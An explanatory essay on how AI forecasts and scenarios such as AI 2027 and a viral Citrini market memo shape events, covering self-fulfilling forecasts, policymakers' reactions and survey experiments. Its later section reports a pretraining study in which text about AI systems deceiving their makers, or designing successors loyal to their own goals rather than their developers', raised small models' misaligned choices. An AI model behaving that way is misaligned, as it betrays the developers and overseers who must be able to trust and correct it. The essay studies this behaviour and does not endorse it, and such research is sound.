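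AI could make grading less work, but the early attempts need checking. When the evaluator of the 2021 scenario had OpenAI's o3-mini grade the predictions without web access, its scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. *How did Leo do* (2026) used Claude to check *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from 2024 in which Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027. A reader soon disputed the review's figure for Anthropic's revenue.

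Even the best version of this test could check a predicted AI takeover only after it had happened. The test could check predictions about the earlier steps sooner, unless people read the scenarios and acted in time to prevent those steps.

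## How stories about AI affect the future they describe

Suppose a story predicts that an AI company will lose control of its systems in 2028. Officials read it and order stricter monitoring, and no company loses control that year. The forecast looks equally wrong whether the story prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one.

People still argue about whether warnings of the year 2000 computer problem prevented a disaster or exaggerated the risk. Programmers warned that software would fail on 1 January 2000 because it stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little broke. Sceptics point out that countries that spent much less also had few failures. This is the right kind of comparison because it shows what happened where fewer people acted on the warning, but it doesn't settle the matter, since those countries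 relied less on computers and could use software that others had already fixed.

A forecaster can try to allow for readers' reactions. Suppose an accident has a 40% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts precautions that reduce the chance by half a point. Publishing 40% would then cut the chance to 20%. The only forecast that would still be correct after publication is about 27%, the solution of x = 40 − x/2. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that election forecasters can always find such a figure if voters' response changes smoothly with the forecast, but they have to know what the response will be. Officials who saw only the 27% figure would also miss the fact they most need, that the chance is 40% if nobody acts on the forecast.

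A forecast can also cause what it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail.

A story about an AI race could help cause one. Imagine two companies that each choose between racing and being careful. Being careful is worth 10 to a company if its rival is careful too, and nothing if the rival races. Racing is worth 6 whatever the rival does. A company that thinks its rival will race with probability q expects 10(1 − q) from being careful, so it will race if q is above 40%. If a persuasive story about a race raises both companies' estimates from 30% to 50%, they both race and the story comes true. A story about two careful companies would also have come true if they had believed it.

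### Forecasts that begin with "if"

Authors can avoid part of this problem by forecasting what will happen if no one slows AI development. A government that reads the forecast and slows development hasn't proved it wrong, because the forecast's condition no longer holds. Lifland and colleagues, for example, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

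A forecast of what will happen if nobody slows AI development is harder to test than an unconditional one, because it can't be scored if someone does slow down. The author also needs to define slowing down in advance. Otherwise, if a company delays one model by two weeks and the predicted disaster doesn't happen, the author can claim that the condition failed, and critics can claim that it held.

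Even the forecasts that people can score may mislead, because governments are more likely to slow AI down when the danger looks serious. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 60% chance of disaster if no one slows it down, or fairly mild, with a 10% chance. Governments would slow it down in 80% of the dangerous cases and 20% of the mild ones. The cases without a slowdown would then be mostly mild, and only 20% would end in disaster, compared with 35% if governments never slowed AI down. A forecaster could therefore be perfectly calibrated on the question "What happens if no one slows down?" and still understate what slowing down achieves.

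A condition does little about self-fulfilling forecasts. An executive who reads what will happen if nobody slows down may conclude that nobody will.

### Whether AI 2027 hides human choice

Saffron Huang, co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in AI, made this kind of objection to AI 2027. According to *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, she and another critic argued that the scenario obscures the influence people have over AI and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. They compared the scenario to *The Ministry for the Future*, Kim Stanley Robinson's novel about climate change. Jasmine Sun, who interviewed Kokotajlo, took the comparison as a compliment because she loved the novel and thinks there are already plenty of policy reports.

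Kokotajlo responds to the charge of false certainty by saying that people should write more branching scenarios, so that readers don't mistake one path for the future. He especially wants optimists at AI companies to describe how things go well, with at least a tenth of the detail in AI 2027. He was disappointed by an essay in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, listed what would happen in 2025, 2026 and 2027 but said much less about how to make AI safe or who would control it. Kokotajlo found it ironic that AI 2027's own slowdown ending was, in his view, the most detailed positive vision of AI anyone had written. His team has since added AI 2040.

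AI 2027's second ending is a good answer to the complaint that the scenario offers only one future. It is less helpful for showing human influence, because a second ending by the same authors can leave the same people without a role. The two endings divide when a small committee votes, which makes one human decision look enormously important, but voters, courts and trade unions have little to do in either ending. Someone who thinks they could change the outcome would have to write a story in which they try. Kokotajlo invites critics to do this by taking AI 2027 as given up to the point where they disagree and continuing from there.

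Sun also asked Kokotajlo whether AI 2027 could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, as sometimes happens when developers watch a dystopian film and decide to build what they saw. He said this worry keeps him up at night a bit. He expects AI companies to use the scenario in pitches to investors, and to cite China or a less careful rival as a reason to cut corners on safety. But he thinks AI 2027 has little effect on them, because they would find another justification without it. He also compared keeping quiet to riding a bus toward a cliff and telling nobody, in case the driver hears and accelerates.

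In the bus comparison, whether a warning helps depends on who listens. Warning the passengers is clearly right if they can make the driver brake. But the warning could do harm if only the driver takes it seriously and is racing another bus.

### Officials who read it

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027, the paper by Douthat's earlier guest Kokotajlo. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

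A policymaker who reads a scenario may not act on it. Vance might have remembered the race with China, the misaligned AI or only that he wins the 2028 election in the story. He might have changed his mind about the danger without changing any policy, or used the story to support a policy he already favoured. In his remarks, he didn't identify any decision that he made differently because of it. He also didn't need AI 2027 to make him concerned about China, since the United States had restricted chip exports there two and a half years before it came out.

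Congressional staff also commented on a draft, but the team had asked them to, so this is better evidence of the team's contacts than of the scenario's influence. Showing that a story changed a decision would require policy drafts from before and after officials read the story, or testimony from the people who wrote the policy. Even then, the story might have affected only when the decision was made.

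In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) borrow the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared vision of a desirable future that technology helps to bring about. They compare three texts: a warning of extinction by MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress, and a text by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) that focuses on injustice in present-day AI and defends the right not to build a harmful system at all.

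According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, the stories told by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the author's own remedy. MIRI's is a global "off switch", Andreessen's is free markets, and DAIR's is a transfer of power to marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that this narrows the policies governments consider. They see similar thinking in American rules from 2023 that applied to AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as if danger grew with computing power, and in the EU's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI into risk categories in advance. They would prefer regulators to monitor what AI systems do in practice and adjust the rules.

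Oldenburg and Papyshev usefully point out that the optimists' manifesto can also make one future seem inevitable. But a resemblance between a manifesto and a law doesn't show that one influenced the other, and they admit that it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers. The MIRI text they chose dates from 2025, after both the American order and the AI Act, so it can't have shaped either, although MIRI's ideas are much older. Regulators also had a simpler reason to use computing power as a threshold, since they can measure it before anyone uses the model.

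Critics may be too quick to call a warning deterministic. "This will happen unless we stop it" is a conditional forecast, and it gives people a reason to act. Such a warning becomes a problem when its author considers only one way to prevent the outcome.

### Do stories of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics worry that people who think about extinction will stop caring about biased software or deepfake pornography. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* quotes an interviewee who praised the stories in books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark. The interviewee said these stories make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

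In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether stories about existential risk draw attention away from AI's present harms. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated which outcomes AI could cause, how likely they were and how much they would matter.

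The headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction. Ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. But participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, and the headlines did not consistently reduce their concern about those harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms.

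One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, the headlines about extinction lowered ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But the three experiments tested 69 hypotheses, so a few results would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, the result fell just short of statistical significance. In the third experiment, the same ratings rose by 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which is strong evidence against a fall as large as the one in the second experiment.

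These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care less about present harms. They are weaker evidence about long stories, because no participants read one. Participants could also rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a ministry with money for twenty inspectors has to decide what they inspect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, draws this distinction. It contrasts the result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible, and notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

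### A story that shook Wall Street

On 22 February 2026, a small investment research firm, Citrini Research, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI, and at first profits and share prices rise. The companies spend their savings on more AI, which lets them dismiss more people. Workers without jobs stop spending, borrowers default, and the trouble spreads to insurers and mortgages. American unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 38% from its peak in October 2026.

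Citrini Research called its piece "a scenario, not a prediction" in a preface reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, and hoped it would leave readers better prepared for unlikely disasters. The day after publication, the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7%. Co-author Alap Shah said he had expected a small reaction, according to Meduza's *Доклад исследовательской группы Citrini Research привел к падению фондовых индексов в США* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by self-published fiction.

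The Supreme Court had also struck down many of Donald Trump's tariffs that Friday, and on Saturday he said that he would impose a temporary 15% tariff on other countries. AP's *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026) put the tariffs first in its explanation and investors' worries about AI second. Shares were also very expensive by historical standards. Fortune (2026) quotes one commentary that described the market as "looking for an excuse to fall", probably for reasons beyond AI.

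The fall in the whole market is therefore weak evidence of the story's effect. Falls in individual companies' shares are better evidence, but only in some cases. IBM fell 13.2%, its worst day since 2000, but City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* reports that Anthropic had just announced a tool for COBOL, an old programming language that banks run on IBM's machines, so the story may not have been the only cause. Datadog and two other software companies that the memo mentioned each fell more than 9%, but a general software fund fell 4.7%, so worries about the whole industry may account for about half of those companies' falls.

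The best evidence for the story's influence is the 6.6% fall in DoorDash's shares. Meduza reports that the memo presented the delivery company as a prime example of a business that AI agents would ruin, because drivers and customers could use them to arrange deliveries much more cheaply. Tariffs don't easily explain why a food delivery company would fall more than six times as far as the market. Shares in American Express, which the memo also singled out, fell 7.2%, according to The Daily Upside's *Hypothetical AI Doomsday Scenario Lights Up Wall Street’s HALO Trade* (2026). A proper test would compare the companies in the memo with similar ones it left out, and check whether the difference lasted longer than a few days.

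Traders who thought the story was nonsense could still sell DoorDash on Monday morning because other people had read it. A scenario about a market crash can partly fulfill itself this way by causing a small market fall, but it can't make AI agents good enough to replace office workers.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman likened the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which many listeners reportedly took for news. Historians have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic. People like stories about the power of stories, which is a reason to be cautious about accounts of the more recent reaction too.

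Within four days, the memo also drew a serious rebuttal from a large trading firm, which accused the memo's believers of ignoring basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Regardless of how the memo affected their shares, investors who read both the memo and the rebuttal probably understood the question better than they had the week before.

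### When AI reads the stories

Stories about AI can now influence language models as well as people. Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, in a stage called pretraining. Some of that text is about AI systems that deceive their makers. If a model learns from it how an AI is supposed to behave, stories about misaligned AI could help make the model misaligned.

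*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of four models trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most text about AI, along with text about sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems misbehaving in the third model's data and behaving well in the fourth's.

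The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions that describe a situation and offer an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, based on AI 2027, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in one set of questions, drawn from articles and similar sources, but not those in a second set, drawn from textbooks.

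| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The extra text about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned answers by six points on the questions it resembled and had no effect on the others. Each question has two answers, so random guessing would give a rate of 50%, which is about the rate of the model trained on the most text about misaligned AI. The text about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to unfamiliar questions. These documents often showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it.

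Tice and colleagues trained their models further, as developers do before releasing them. After this training, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AI. The model trained on extra text about misaligned AI behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the behaviour that later training discouraged. However, the order of training mattered, and some versions that were given the text about misaligned AI later remained worse.

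Removing text about AI from the filtered model's pretraining data cut misaligned choices by 14 points on one set and 18 on the other. This result looks the worst for AI risk stories, but the filter flagged about 9% of all pretraining documents, including ordinary discussion of AI, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the stories. A single story is also very short compared with the five billion artificial tokens in the pretraining data of each of the last two models. It would take about 125,000 copies of a 40,000-token story to match that amount.

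The models were also far smaller than leading ones, and the researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance. They measured which of two answers a model picks, not what it does when it has tools and a long task. The later training left out several methods that AI companies use. The experiment shows that text about AI can change how a small model answers questions about AI, but it is still unknown whether such text would change what a leading model does.

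Kokotajlo doesn't think authors should worry much about training data. He told Sun that if an AI's decision to take over depends on whether it has read AI 2027, its developers are building it the wrong way. He compared such a system to a rocket with raccoons living in the machinery: someone should remove the raccoons, but nobody should board the rocket even then. He makes a persuasive case that developers are responsible, because they choose the training data and can add stories about well-behaved AI, apparently with little loss of ability (two to four percentage points on general tests in this study). But his argument doesn't show that AI risk stories have no effect on AI behavior, and developers have built systems carelessly before.

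### What authors can do

Authors can state the condition in a form that someone else could check, such as "if no government limits training runs before 2028" instead of the vague "if no one slows down." They can also say how likely the condition is to hold, and how likely a disaster would be with and without a limit.

Alternative stories help most when they come from people who disagree. When one team publishes both a disaster and a rescue, both stories may depend on decisions by the same few people. A trade unionist or a Chinese official might write a story in which different people make the important decisions.

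An author who wants to keep a risk story out of AI training data can easily add a unique string of characters to it. People who design tests for AI often put such a string in their files so that developers can find the files and exclude them from training. Softening a forecast so that models trained on it behave better would be a mistake, because human readers would then get a forecast that its author doesn't believe.

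Whether to publish a story about AI risk depends on probabilities that nobody has measured. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 10%. A story has a 5% chance of prompting safeguards that cut the risk to 6%, and a 10% chance of speeding up a race between companies, which raises it to 13%. The expected benefit is 0.2 percentage points and the expected harm is 0.3, so the author should not publish it. If Kokotajlo is right that companies would race anyway, the story's chance of speeding them up might be only 2%. The expected harm is then 0.06 points, and the author should publish.
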